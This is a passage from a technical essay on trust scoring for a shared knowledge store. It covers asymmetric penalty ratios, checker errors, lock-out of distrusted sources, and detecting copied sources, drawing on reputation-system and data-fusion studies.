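The constant ρ sets the size of the penalty, and η sets how slowly trust builds. In most of the simulations, η was 1 and ρ was the natural logarithm of 2, so each corrupted piece halved a user's trust. A user with 200 clean pieces has a trust of 0.995, and one corrupted piece cuts it to about 0.50. Further clean pieces cannot lift it above 0.5 as long as the corrupted piece counts in full. When simulated attackers alternated between clean and corrupted pieces, their trust fell below 0.1 within ten exchanges, while a simple ratio of clean pieces to all pieces stayed at 0.5 or above.

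Kang and Wu let records of corrupted pieces fade, though more slowly than records of clean ones. The bad records fade partly because a congested network can damage an honest user's data, and partly so that a reformed user can return.

They also claim to prove that a run of corrupted pieces always lowers trust by more than an equally long run of clean ones raises it, if ρ is greater than ln(1 + 1/η). The proof fails for users with short records. With η at 2 and one clean piece on record, trust is 0.33. Ten more clean pieces raise it by 0.51, while ten corrupted ones can lower it by at most 0.33. The moving average with 30% losses and 10% gains has a similar limit, since below a score of 0.25 a confirmation raises the score more than a refutation lowers it.

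The ratio of 999 comes from Salimitari, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020), in *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks*, who scored the combined data from a network of connected devices. Their score runs from −1 to 1, and data below 0 counts as unusable. The weight of each new reading depends on the network's standing and on the reading itself:

| Running score | New reading | Weight of the new reading |
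|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0.99 |
| Good | Bad | 0.999 |
| Bad | Good | 0.001 |
| Bad | Bad | 0.001 |

One bad reading almost completely replaces a good history, and later good readings raise the score very slowly. If the score drops to −0.5 and every later reading is +0.5, the score takes 693 readings to return to 0.

Salimitari and colleagues tested the rule in their own simulation, with two attacks lasting 50 time steps each. An average over the whole history reacted too slowly to the attacks, and an ordinary moving average restored trust as soon as each attack ended. Their rule avoided both faults, but the simulation ended after 200 quiet steps, when good readings would have closed only about 18% of the gap. They suggest gentler weights for networks where noise can corrupt honest data. A knowledge store would also need gentler weights, because with the ones they tested, one mistaken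 refutation could exclude an honest source until hundreds more of its claims had been checked.

Pant and Yu also slow the recovery, by keeping a record of past violations alongside the trust score. This record fades by about 3% per period and reduces the gain from each cooperative act. With their typical values, the source that fell to 0.49 after two lies would need 34 true claims to regain 0.9, instead of 16.

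### The long-run effect of a penalty ratio

The effect of a penalty ratio on a source that errs at a steady rate follows from a short calculation. Call the gain rate g, the penalty ratio r and the score s. A confirmation raises the score by g(1 − s), and a refutation lowers it by rgs. If checks refute a share f of the source's claims, the average gain per claim is (1 − f)g(1 − s) and the average loss is frgs. The score settles around the level where the two are equal. The gain rate cancels out, which leaves:

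long-run mean score = (1 − f) / ((1 − f) + rf)

With r = 1, the mean score is 1 − f, the share of claims that hold. With r = 3, a source that is right 90% of the time averages 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75, so the score no longer estimates the source's reliability.

Suppose the store accepts claims from sources that average at least 0.7. With r = 1, a source can lie in 30% of its claims and still be accepted. With r = 3, the limit is 12.5%, and with r = 10 it is about 4%.

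A penalty ratio of r divides a source's odds of being right by r. A source that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, which a ratio of 3 reduces to 3 to 1, or a score of 0.75. A store could exclude the same sources in the long run by raising its threshold from 0.7 to 0.875 and keeping a symmetric score, which would still show how reliable each source is.

The formula assumes that lies come at random times. A source that knows its own score can do better by lying only when that score is at or above the threshold. The asymmetric rule limits this strategy but does not prevent it. At a loss rate of 30% and a gain rate of 10%, the source can settle into a cycle of 4 lies in every 25 claims, or 16%, all told while the store still accepts its claims.

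### When a false claim does more harm than a lost truth

Wrongly believing a claim can do more harm than wrongly doubting it, so it seems natural to be harsher on sources of false claims. An agent that wrongly believes a backup exists may delete the only copy of a database, while an agent that wrongly doubts it may lose only the few minutes that another check takes.

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, L the harm from accepting it if it is false, and M the harm from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected harm of (1 − p)L, and rejecting it has an expected harm of pM. Accepting is better when:

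p > L / (L + M)

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a false acceptance does nine times as much harm as a false rejection, the threshold is 0.9. The relative harm doesn't affect p, so the agent with the database should refuse to act on a claim that is 80% likely to be true but still consider it 80% likely.

A store has many readers, and some can tolerate more error than others. An agent collecting ideas for tests might reasonably use a claim with a probability of 0.6, since a wrong idea leads to only one failed test. If the store reports its estimates without lowering them to protect the most cautious reader, it avoids misinforming the others, and each reader can apply a threshold that suits its own task.

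Building a penalty for errors into the score may also make a cautious reader apply the same caution twice. Suppose that accepting a false claim does a reader nine times as much harm as rejecting a true one, so the proper threshold is 0.9. If the score already includes a penalty ratio of 3, a source needs odds of 27 to 1 of being right to pass. Its error rate would have to be below 3.6%, when that balance of harms justifies accepting up to 10%. A reader who knows the penalty ratio can correct for this by multiplying the score's odds by 3, but only if the score has settled at its long-run level.

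The harm of excluding honest sources can also justify more than one threshold. In Kang and Wu's simulation, users refused data from anyone with trust below 0.5, accepted it from anyone at 0.9 or above, and accepted it half the time in between. This gave higher data rates than a single threshold of 0.8 because it excluded fewer honest users with poor network connections. A knowledge store could send claims in the middle band to a reviewer instead of accepting half of them at random.

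To deter lying, a store can take away a privilege, such as the right to add entries without review, and return it only after a long run of true claims. This punishes the source without distorting the estimate of its reliability that readers get.

### What the evidence about people supports

Pant and Yu base their ratio of about 3 on the psychology of trust, citing the finding in Slovic's *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust erodes about three times as fast as it builds. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of training environments for learning agents, uses the same ratio and justifies it similarly, citing research on marriages, repeated games and product failures. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiation between language models, instead has agents update their trust by an ordinary moving average, with no separate rate for bad behaviour.

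The psychologist Paul Slovic asked students to rate how much invented news items about a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news had much more effect than good news. Slovic called this the asymmetry principle, that trust is easier to destroy than to create. But the students rated the effect of single imagined events, not how fast trust changes from one event to the next, so their ratings cannot supply a penalty ratio. Pant and Yu also report a median ratio of 3.0 across 78,125 versions of their model. Since the rates of gain and loss are inputs to the model, this result cannot show that the ratio is right.

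Later surveys also found the asymmetry, but found it to be less general. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Negative events had more effect overall, but people with clear views for or against the food mostly interpreted events in line with those views. Since opinion in Britain leaned against the food, this tendency alone could make negative events appear to have more effect. But negative events also had more effect among people with intermediate views, so the tendency does not fully explain the asymmetry.

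Two other surveys, on trust in the nuclear industry and the food supply, found that the effect of news depended on people's initial trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad (*New Information and Social Trust*, 2002). *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations* found a similar result in an experimental survey of 393 student nurses. A lack of open communication about risks at work lowered their trust more than open communication raised it, and their resulting level of trust affected how they took further information.

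The asymmetry between losing and gaining trust also seems to depend on the kind of news. White and Eiser (2005) proposed in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* that it would be weaker for general policies than for specific information, and that it would depend on how dangerous the hazard was. Eiser and White also identified a type of error that increases trust, in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*.

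All these studies measured what people said, whereas Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed the histories of sellers on eBay. A seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% afterwards. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first one and had much less effect on sales.

This is good evidence that buyers react to bad news, but it doesn't show that they overreact or apply an extra penalty. Nearly all feedback on eBay was positive, so a negative rating was rare and informative, as in the example of careful and careless sources. A buyer who followed Bayes' rule would also react sharply to one. Later complaints may have arrived faster because sellers took less care once they had lost a clean record. If so, the penalty deterred them only until the first complaint.

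Even a precise measurement of how people trust would not settle how a machine should. The people in Slovic's study were judging the managers of a nuclear plant, where one failure may be a disaster, so their answers may reflect both how reliable they thought the managers were and how much harm a mistake would do. A store can estimate these separately. It can also keep exact counts for thousands of sources and work out how much an error reveals about each kind of claim, which people rarely do. And if human behaviour were reason enough to adopt a rule, a store should also interpret new evidence to fit existing opinions, as Poortinga and Pidgeon's respondents did.

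### The value of a new name

Cabral and Hortacsu also found that eBay sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave, and that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average. A lower score does not deter a source that has already decided to leave, and in many systems that source can return under another name.

Prost's rule for losses and gains requires reputation to be slower to earn than to lose, and a fresh identity to be worth less than a damaged one. These requirements are in tension because a harsher penalty makes it more attractive to abandon a damaged identity. If new sources start at 0.5, a loss rate of 30% makes a new name the better choice after two lies, when the old score has fallen to 0.49. At a loss rate of 10%, it takes seven lies.

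The store can lower the starting score. If new sources start at 0.1, a source that began near 1 and loses 30% of its score per lie still scores higher under its old name than under a new one until the seventh lie. A lower starting score also slows honest newcomers. At a gain rate of 10%, a source that starts at 0.5 reaches a threshold of 0.7 after 5 confirmed claims, while one that starts at 0.1 needs 11. In a store that checks one claim in ten, the newcomer would have to make about 110 true claims, on average, before the store accepted its claims without further support.

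The alternative is to make new names hard to get. Prost's design requires existing members to vouch for a newcomer, risking some of their own reputation, and places the newcomer on probation. A company that issues one identity to each employee or agent has less need for either measure, because nobody can get a second name at will. It can start honest newcomers at the average for their group and still impose heavy losses of trust. A store that reads the open web can't limit names this way, because anybody can register another website for a few dollars.

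## When does fast loss of trust punish the wrong source?

A test run, a person or another model can refute a true claim by mistake. If the writer misreported what the source said, even a correct refutation can wrongly count against the source. A high penalty ratio increases the effect of both mistakes.

### Errors in checking

Suppose that a source errs in 2% of its claims, and that a checker catches every error but also refutes 5% of true claims. Out of 1,000 claims, the checker refutes the 20 false ones and 49 of the 980 true ones, which makes 69, or 6.9%. About seven in ten of these refutations are the checker's own mistakes. The long-run score formula gives the source these mean scores:

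| Penalty ratio | With a perfect checker | With this checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

The checker's mistakes lower the score by 0.05 when trust falls as fast as it rises, and by 0.26 when it falls ten times as fast. At that ratio, even a source that never erred would average only 0.66.

Such a score no longer works as a probability. A reader who treated 0.57 as one would consider the source's claims little better than a coin toss, although 98% are true. Correcting for the penalty ratio recovers only the share of claims that the checker confirms (93.1%). The reader would also have to divide by 0.95 to allow for the true claims it refutes. That requires knowing the checker's error rate, which the store can learn only by testing the checker.

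Symmetric scores stay closer to the truth when the checks are sound. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a shared service where agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. In the paper's own simulation of Cairn with honest raters, the symmetric beta scores for unreliable agents ended within 0.017 of the agents' true accuracy on average.

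A higher penalty ratio can exclude many more honest sources without separating them any better from liars. *IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) presents a scheme for networks in which vehicles warn one another of road hazards. Vehicles that witness an event compare other vehicles' reports with their own observations, and a central authority excludes any vehicle whose trust stays below a threshold for three rounds. In the author's own simulation, about a quarter of 150 vehicles lied about serious hazards and about one another. Raising the penalty ratio from 5 to 7, with the threshold unchanged, caught 95% of the attackers instead of 90%, but wrongly excluded 26.1% of the honest vehicles instead of 7.8%. The scores ranked attackers below honest vehicles exactly as well as before, so the change had only pushed more honest scores under the threshold. At a ratio of 2.5, the scores ranked them less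 well, which suggests that some asymmetry was useful in this setting.

Unreliable checks are a reason for a smaller asymmetry between losing and gaining trust. In the earlier example, careful sources err in 1% of claims and careless ones in 20%, and with a perfect checker one refutation cancelled about 14 confirmations. If the checker also refutes 5% of true claims, it refutes about 6% of the careful sources' claims and 24% of the careless ones'. A refutation is then only about four times as likely to come from a careless source as from a careful one, and it cancels six or seven confirmations.

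*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) runs into the same problem in designing rules that make agents report their abilities honestly. It starts with penalties for agents whose test results fall short of their claims. These work if the test is always accurate, but a noisy test will sometimes give a truthful agent a low result and penalise it. For noisy tests, the paper uses proper scoring rules, which give an agent the best average reward for reporting what it believes.

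### Repairing mistaken refutations

IPEK lowers each penalty when the check is less reliable. A vehicle's chance of misperceiving an event rises with distance, up to 10% at the edge of the area where it counts as a witness. The scheme multiplies the penalty by (1 − 2p)(1 − 2q), where p and q are the chances of misperception for the judging vehicle and the reporting vehicle. This factor equals the probability that two honest witnesses agree minus the probability that they disagree. It is 1 when both vehicles are at the centre, so the full penalty applies, and falls to 0.64 when both are at the edge, where honest witnesses agree 82% of the time and disagree 18%.

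This adjustment made little difference in the tests. It slightly improved detection when attackers lied only about hazards, but weakened it against on-off attackers who also lied about other vehicles, and Abasıkeleş-Turgut claims no consistent benefit. This may be partly because the factor never removes more than 36% of a penalty and gives liars the same discount. Checks in a knowledge store vary more in reliability, from running the code to asking a model whether a claim sounds right, so the adjustment could matter more there. Using it would require estimating how reliable each kind of check is.

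A store can also recheck each refutation before counting it against the source. In the opening example, this takes 69 extra checks per 1,000 claims. If the second checker has the same error rates but errs independently, it will uphold only two or three of the 49 mistaken refutations. The mean score at a penalty ratio of 10 will then rise from 0.57 to 0.81. The gain will be smaller if the two checkers tend to make the same mistakes.

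Some mistakes are discovered only later, when somebody appeals or when a refuted claim turns out to have been an early report of a change. With a beta score, the store can reverse the refutation by moving one count from b to a. A moving average is harder to correct. Suppose a mistaken refutation cuts a score from 0.95 to 0.665, and five confirmations then raise it to 0.80. Adding back the lost 0.285 would give 1.09, which is above the maximum of 1. The store has to recalculate every step since the mistake, which gives 0.97. Cairn's permanent log of ratings makes this recalculation possible. In Pant and Yu's model, a reversal would also have to clear the record of past violations, because that record limits how far trust can recover.

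Appeals take up reviewers' time. They also favour sources that can contest a refutation, such as colleagues, over testing tools, which can't, and website owners, who will probably never hear of it. Reviewers also have to deal with deliberately false refutations, which a rival may file in large numbers.

### Charging the source for the writer's mistakes

Now suppose the source is a website that is right 98% of the time, and the agent reading it misreports 10% of its claims, each time producing a false entry. At a penalty ratio of 3, the misreadings alone would lower the website's mean score to 0.71, and the checker's mistakes alone would lower it to 0.82. Together they would lower it to 0.63, so a store with a threshold of 0.7 would reject the website only if both faults were present. Out of 1,000 entries, the checker refutes about 162, and only 18 of those are errors by the website.

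If the store has kept the originals, it can avoid this by comparing each refuted entry with its original before lowering any score. In this example, that means rereading 162 originals per 1,000 entries.

When nobody can establish whose mistake it was, the store can leave the source's score alone. *MiniRep* (2026), which combines the answers of several language models that debate a question, does this when it cannot extract an answer from a model's response. It leaves the response out of the vote but does not change the model's record. This does little harm in a debate, because an unreadable answer has no influence. It would do more harm in a store, since a website could escape blame for false claims by deleting the pages they came from.

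### Hard subjects

A single score also penalizes sources that cover hard subjects. Suppose the best sources err in 1% of claims about documented commands but in 20% of diagnoses of intermittent faults. At a penalty ratio of 3, an expert on intermittent faults has an average score of 0.57. A source that errs in 5% of its claims about commands, five times the best rate, averages 0.86. With a threshold of 0.7, the store would keep the careless source and lose its best information about faults. Readers should still be less sure of a diagnosis than of a documented command, but the store can show this by labelling the diagnosis as 80% likely.

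A store that keeps a separate score for each subject can compare the expert with other people who diagnose faults. *TrustFlow* (2026), a proposed ranking system for AI agents, gives each agent a list of scores because a single number cannot represent expertise in several fields.

Scoring a source separately on each subject leaves less evidence for each score. If a source has 60 checked claims spread evenly over 12 subjects, each score rests on five. For a source that is right 80% of the time, the standard deviation of the beta curve rises from about 0.05 with all 60 claims to 0.16 with five. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) supplements the evidence for each skill with evidence from related skills. An attacker can exploit this by earning trust in one skill and abusing it in another, which becomes easier the more evidence the system borrows.

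How finely to divide the scores depends on what other information the store holds. Dong and colleagues found that pooling pages with too few statements reduced the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.090 when all sources started with the same default score. When known facts set the starting scores, pooling raised the error slightly, from 0.054 to 0.059. Known facts helped detailed scores most, which often had little other evidence behind them.

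### Serious errors

Under a flat penalty, a source loses as much trust for a wrong release date as for a command that deletes data. A store can penalize small errors less by scaling the penalty to the severity of the error. In IPEK, the penalty ratio ranges from 1.8 for trivial events in unimportant places to 4.95 for serious events in critical ones. If a vehicle with a trust of 0.8 falsely reports one of these serious events, its trust falls to 0.27. It then needs 43 correct reports of trivial events to recover, or nine of serious ones.

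Adjusting for severity is useful against sources that earn trust on trivial matters and lie about important ones. Abasıkeleş-Turgut measured detection with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attackers caught with the share of exclusions that were correct. Against attackers who lied only about serious events, F1 was 0.85 with the adjustment and 0.75 without it. Against on-off attackers who ignored severity and also lied about other vehicles, the adjustment made it slightly harder to tell attackers from honest vehicles.

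This protection lowers the trust scores of honest sources that report on important subjects. If judges mistakenly reject 5% of an honest vehicle's reports, its trust drifts towards 0.91 when it reports trivial events and 0.79 when it reports serious ones. In a knowledge store, a source that reports security flaws would score lower than an equally accurate one that reports spelling mistakes. The store can avoid this by letting severity affect a source's privileges but not its score.

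### Strike rules

A strike rule excludes a source after a fixed number of errors, however many claims it has made. If a source errs in 0.5% of its claims, the chance of at least one error is 5% in ten claims and 99% in 1,000. A three-strike rule is still biased against prolific sources. A source with a 0.5% error rate has an 88% chance of being excluded within 1,000 claims, while a source that errs 20% of the time but makes only ten claims has a 32% chance.

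Escalating penalties can have the same effect. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which agents report one another for breaking rules. With symmetric updates, an agent could file two false reports for every valid one and keep a positive reputation indefinitely. The paper's remedy penalizes the second false report twice as heavily as the first, the third three times as heavily, and so on. Any agent that files a steady mixture of valid and false reports then loses reputation over time, even an honest agent that occasionally makes a mistake. With starting counts of 1 and a base penalty of 1, an agent that errs in 1% of its reports has a reputation of 0.95 after 1,000 reports, 0.66 after 10,000 and 0.17 after 100,000.

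Judging a source by its error rate removes this bias. But it also lets a large source hide more lies, since a limit of 2% allows 20 false claims in 1,000. A store that judges sources this way still needs a separate response to a single dangerous falsehood.

### Lock-out

A source's score can recover only while the store keeps checking the source's claims. If the store stops using a source that falls below the threshold, it also stops collecting the evidence that could raise the score, so a mistaken low score becomes permanent.

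In IPEK, the authority stops processing feedback about a vehicle once it has excluded that vehicle, so later feedback can't restore the vehicle's trust. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system for agents, has a similar problem. It blocks any agent whose trust is below 0.3 from writing, so the agent can't regain trust through consistent writing, which is one of the ways to earn it.

Lock-out can turn a gradual penalty into a one-strike rule. With a loss rate of 30%, one refutation drops any score to below 0.7. The source in the opening example has a mean score of 0.82 at a penalty ratio of 3, but the checker refutes 6.9% of the source's claims. A store that stops checking a source once its score falls below 0.7 would therefore lock this one out after 14 or 15 checked claims on average. In about seven cases out of ten, the refutation would be the checker's mistake.

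Mistaken exclusions can also lead to further mistakes. When about 30% of the vehicles in the IPEK simulation lied at every opportunity, both about hazards and about one another, F1 was 0.70 if the authority only scored the vehicles and 0.56 if it also excluded those with low scores. F1 fell because the authority had excluded honest witnesses, whose feedback identified the attackers. With 25% attackers or fewer, exclusion improved the results because it mostly removed liars' feedback.

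Some methods of combining evidence can lock a source out even without a threshold. Under Bayes' rule, a source with zero probability of being honest stays at zero, because no likelihood ratio can change it. Dempster's rule has the same problem. IPEK instead uses Yager's rule, which converts conflicting evidence into uncertainty. If the record is entirely against a vehicle and new evidence supports trust with a weight of 0.6, 0.6 of the distrust becomes uncertainty, which later evidence can turn into trust.

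In the test where a quarter of the vehicles sent false reports about serious events, Yager's rule wrongly excluded 7.8% of honest vehicles and Dempster's rule excluded 1.0%. But in 120 runs with up to 30% attackers that also sent false reports about other vehicles, Dempster's rule scored attackers above honest vehicles 12 times, compared with once for Yager's.

Bandit theory, a branch of statistics, studies lock-out as part of the exploration problem. In its standard example, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and can learn about a machine only by playing it. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record may abandon the best machine after an unlucky start and never return to it. If a poor machine starts well, the gambler keeps playing it until its record gets worse, so that mistake corrects itself.

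The same thing happens in a store that starts sources at a beta score of 0.5 and permanently drops any whose score falls below that. It would lose about 7% of sources as good as the one in the opening example, and nearly all of those losses would happen at the first check.

People also learn too little about those they distrust. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March called this kind of bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. In a 2010 experiment, Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning showed people videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one in a money game. Participants underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Those who learned the outcome for every stranger became less cynical than those who learned it only for the strangers they had trusted.

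### Continuing to check distrusted sources

Chard and colleagues simulated agents that asked one another for answers and rated the results, to test how the choice of whom to ask affects the detection of liars. F1 for detecting liars was 1.00 when agents chose at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to the scores. It fell to 0.07 when they asked only agents that scored at least 0.5 with some evidence behind the score.

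Under Cairn's formula, one bad rating puts a new agent at 0.47, so the filter stops the calls before there is enough evidence to tell whether the agent is a liar. The filter would also block an honest agent that got one bad rating by mistake.

Choosing agents in proportion to their scores therefore preserved most of the detection, but it sent some calls to liars. Cairn also halves the weight of old ratings every three days, so a distrusted agent's score drifts back towards 0.5. Other agents then call it again and soon find out if it is still unreliable, but they also receive more bad answers. This drift would not help under a filter set at 0.5, because the score approaches 0.5 from below without reaching it.

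*MiniRep* gives a model less weight after a suspicious answer and has a cooldown of three tasks, but the model can regain influence through later answers that raise no suspicion. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents maintain, gives every agent a minimum voting weight. This minimum keeps a wrongly distrusted agent involved, but it also guarantees a dishonest agent some influence.

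Unlike the gambler, a knowledge store can check a distrusted source's claims without showing them to readers. Suppose it makes 200 checks a week and reserves 10 of them for 50 excluded sources. Each source then gets one check every five weeks. At a gain rate of 10%, a source that has fallen to 0.49 needs six confirmed claims to get back above 0.7, which would take 30 weeks even if it made no more errors.

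Reserving more checks would shorten the wait but leave fewer for trusted sources, whose errors reach more readers. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models a sender who may mislead a receiver, and an undetected lie leaves the sender's score unchanged. Under that rule, a source that lies in 20% of its claims and is caught in half of those lies would settle at a score of 0.89 instead of 0.80.

The reserved checks are most useful where they are most likely to change a decision. A source with one refuted claim and no confirmed ones has a beta score of 0.33, and one confirmation would raise it to 0.50. A source with 60 refuted claims out of 90 has a similar score, 0.34, but one confirmation would barely change it. Many bandit algorithms account for this by adding a bonus to scores based on little evidence.

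## When is agreement between sources evidence?

A store can count the sources that make a claim much faster than it can check the claim. Three sources may justify more confidence in the claim than one, depending on how they came to agree.

### Three reports of one claim

In the GitHub example, the reader gave the claim a probability of 0.2, and one developer's word raised it to 0.5. Suppose two more developers affirm the claim, and each of the three affirms 80% of real quirks and 20% of imaginary ones. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and if all three developers tested the interface separately, the ratios multiply to 64. The odds rise from 1:4 to 16:1, a probability of 0.94.

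Now suppose the second and third developers only repeated what the first one said. They would have repeated it whether it was true or false, so their reports have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 0.5.

Usually the reader doesn't know whether the last two reports are copies or separate tests. If the two cases are equally likely, the probability of three affirmations is the average of their probabilities. For a true claim, that is the average of 0.8 (copies) and 0.8³ = 0.512 (separate tests), or 0.656. For a false claim, it is the average of 0.2 and 0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.104. The likelihood ratio is 0.656 / 0.104, or about 6.3.

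| Chance that the last two reports are copies | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 19.9 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 6.3 | 0.61 |
| Certain | 4 | 0.50 |

If there is an even chance that two of the three sources copied the other, the probability that the claim is true is 0.61. This is well below 0.72, the midpoint between 0.50 (with copying) and 0.94 (without), because agreement is itself a sign of copying. Three separate testers would all affirm this claim 11% of the time, while one tester and two copiers would do so 32% of the time. Three affirmations therefore raise the probability of copying from 50% to 75%.

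Further agreement can lower the probability that a claim is true. With ten affirmations and a 50% chance that nine are copies, the probability falls to 0.53. Ten separate testers would all affirm a true claim only 11% of the time, so unanimous agreement suggests copying.

### Independence given the truth

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the reports are independent given the truth of the claim, a property that statisticians call conditional independence. For two sources A and B, it means that:

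P(A and B affirm | claim true) = P(A affirms | claim true) × P(B affirms | claim true)

The vertical bar stands for "given that", and the same equation must hold when the claim is false.

Separate testers will still often agree, because both of their results depend on whether the claim is true. In the example, the second developer has a 32% chance of affirming the claim before anyone else has spoken, and a 50% chance once the first developer has affirmed it. The definition allows this, but it requires that when the claim is false, the second developer still has only a 20% chance of affirming it, even if the first already has.

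Sources with separate names or owners aren't necessarily independent. Two developers at different companies may have read the same outdated manual, and one person may run many accounts. Under Mozilla.ai's principle that three organisations should outweigh two, the developers who read the same manual would still count as independent.

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes several ways in which two doctors who agree on a diagnosis may not be independent. They may have used the same test results, talked to each other, or had similar training. These can produce the same pattern of agreement but call for different adjustments. People are poor at allowing for shared evidence, according to experiments the paper cites, but seem to do better at allowing for shared backgrounds.

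Shared evidence limits how much further reports can add. In one of Pilditch and colleagues' examples, two friends predict a storm that initially had a 50% chance. Each relies on a forecast that is right 80% of the time, but sometimes misreports it. The first friend's prediction raises the chance to 68%. The second raises it to 82% if the friends heard different forecasts and 76% if they heard the same one. A second report of the same forecast still helps, because it makes the reader surer of what the forecast was. But no number of friends repeating that forecast could raise the chance above 80%, the forecast's reliability. Likewise, if every developer relied on one manual with the accuracy assumed in the GitHub example, no number of developers could raise the probability of that claim above 0.5.

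A writer that merges several reports into one entry can hide this problem. Pilditch and his co-authors add a third friend, Danny, who hears both predictions and makes his own. They show that Danny's prediction should get the same weight whether the other two used the same forecast or different ones. They argue that a standard Bayesian model can't correct for the dependence once someone else has combined the reports.

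The weights are equal partly because of the particular numbers chosen. Danny predicts a storm 70% of the time when both friends do, 50% when one does and 30% when neither does, so his answer depends only on the average of what he hears. If he predicted a storm only when both friends did, his prediction would have a likelihood ratio of 4.5 with separate forecasts and 3.25 with a shared one. The broader point still holds, because the reader has to know how Danny combines what he hears. A store can avoid this problem by keeping the individual reports that went into a merged entry.

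### Majorities and shared causes of error

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of people vote on a yes-or-no question, that each is right with the same probability, and that their votes are independent given the correct answer. If each voter is right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. When voters are right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time in a group of three and 99% in a group of eleven. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse. At 40%, the majority is right 35% of the time in a group of three and 25% in a group of eleven.

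A shared cause of error limits this improvement. Suppose a misleading manual makes everyone wrong on one question in ten. On the other nine, the voters are independent and each is right 89% of the time, which makes each right 80% of the time overall. A majority of three is right 87% of the time, but no majority, however large, can be right more than 90% of the time. If most of 101 such developers affirmed the GitHub claim, the likelihood ratio would be 90 divided by 10, or 9, and the claim's probability would rise only to 0.69, compared with 0.94 for three fully independent developers.

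Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, extend the case for voting to questions with many possible wrong answers. Voting then works if independent sources are more likely to give the true answer than any particular wrong one. With ten equally likely wrong answers, the most popular answer is the most likely to be true even if each source is right only 10% of the time, because the errors are spread across the ten. Copying removes this advantage by concentrating the errors on one answer.

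### Detecting copies from shared errors

False stories can reach many websites that seem unrelated. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* mentions the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines. Copies seldom name their original, so Xin Luna Dong and two co-authors developed a way to infer copying from the sources' answers alone.

Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and a question has ten equally likely wrong answers. Each source gives any particular wrong answer with probability 0.2 / 10 = 0.02. If the sources work independently, both give that answer with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. If one copies everything from the other, the probability is 0.02. A shared error is therefore 50 times as likely under copying as under independent work. Agreement on the true answer is only 1.25 times as likely, because its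 probability is 0.8 under copying and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 under independent work.

Copiers may also add answers of their own. If a copier takes 80% of its answers from the original, a shared error is about 40 times as likely under copying as under independence, and a shared true answer is 1.2 times as likely, while a disagreement is 5 times as likely under independence. The table shows the results for two sources that both answer ten questions and agree on eight, assuming a 20% prior probability of copying.

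| Same true answer | Same wrong answer | Different answers | Chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 4% |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 59% |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 98% |

The amount of agreement is the same in each case, but two shared errors turn a remote possibility into near certainty.

This calculation changes if some errors are more common than others. Suppose half of all wrong answers give the value from an old version of the software. A source then makes that error with a probability of 0.1, so sharing it favours copying by only 10 to 1, compared with 90 to 1 for each of the other nine errors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) applies the same principle to single reports, giving a report less weight when its source is prone to that particular error.

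Finding shared errors requires knowing which answers are wrong, but working that out by voting requires knowing which sources are copies. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating which answers are true and estimating which sources copied. In their example, five sources give the employers of five researchers, and only the first source gets all five right. The fourth and fifth copied from the third and added mistakes of their own, so a simple vote gets three researchers wrong. At first, the method also estimates an 87% chance of copying between the first two sources, because they agree on three answers. That estimate drops to 18% once the method provisionally accepts those answers as true. The method still flags likely copying among the last three sources because they share errors.

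The method then gives each source's vote less weight the more likely it is to be a copy. If three sources agree, with a 40% chance of copying between each pair and copiers taking 80% of their answers, the three reports count as about 2.1 votes. In the example, this corrects all but one of the employers, and weighting the sources by their estimated accuracy corrects the last. The method has to account for copying from the first round onward. Otherwise copied errors get the most votes and are then mistaken for shared truths, as happened with the old manual when two of three sources relied on it.

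Dong and colleagues tested the method on listings from 877 online bookstores and checked its results against the author names on the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Books with correct authors |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71 |
| Weighting by accuracy | 79 |
| Allowing for copying | 83 |
| Both | 87 |

Over the whole collection, the combined method and the majority vote disagreed about 143 books. When the researchers looked these up, the combined method was right for 119 of them and the majority vote for 15. A vote among only the ten bookstores that others seemed to copy most was right for just 58% of the books, so being copied was no sign of accuracy.

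### Known errors and overlapping coverage

Copy detection works poorly when the original makes few errors. Under the assumptions of the last example, if two sources gave the same ten true answers, the chance that one copied the other would be 61%, which is too uncertain to act on. Missing these copies does little harm while the original is right. But if the original later makes a mistake, the store will count each copy of the mistake as separate support.

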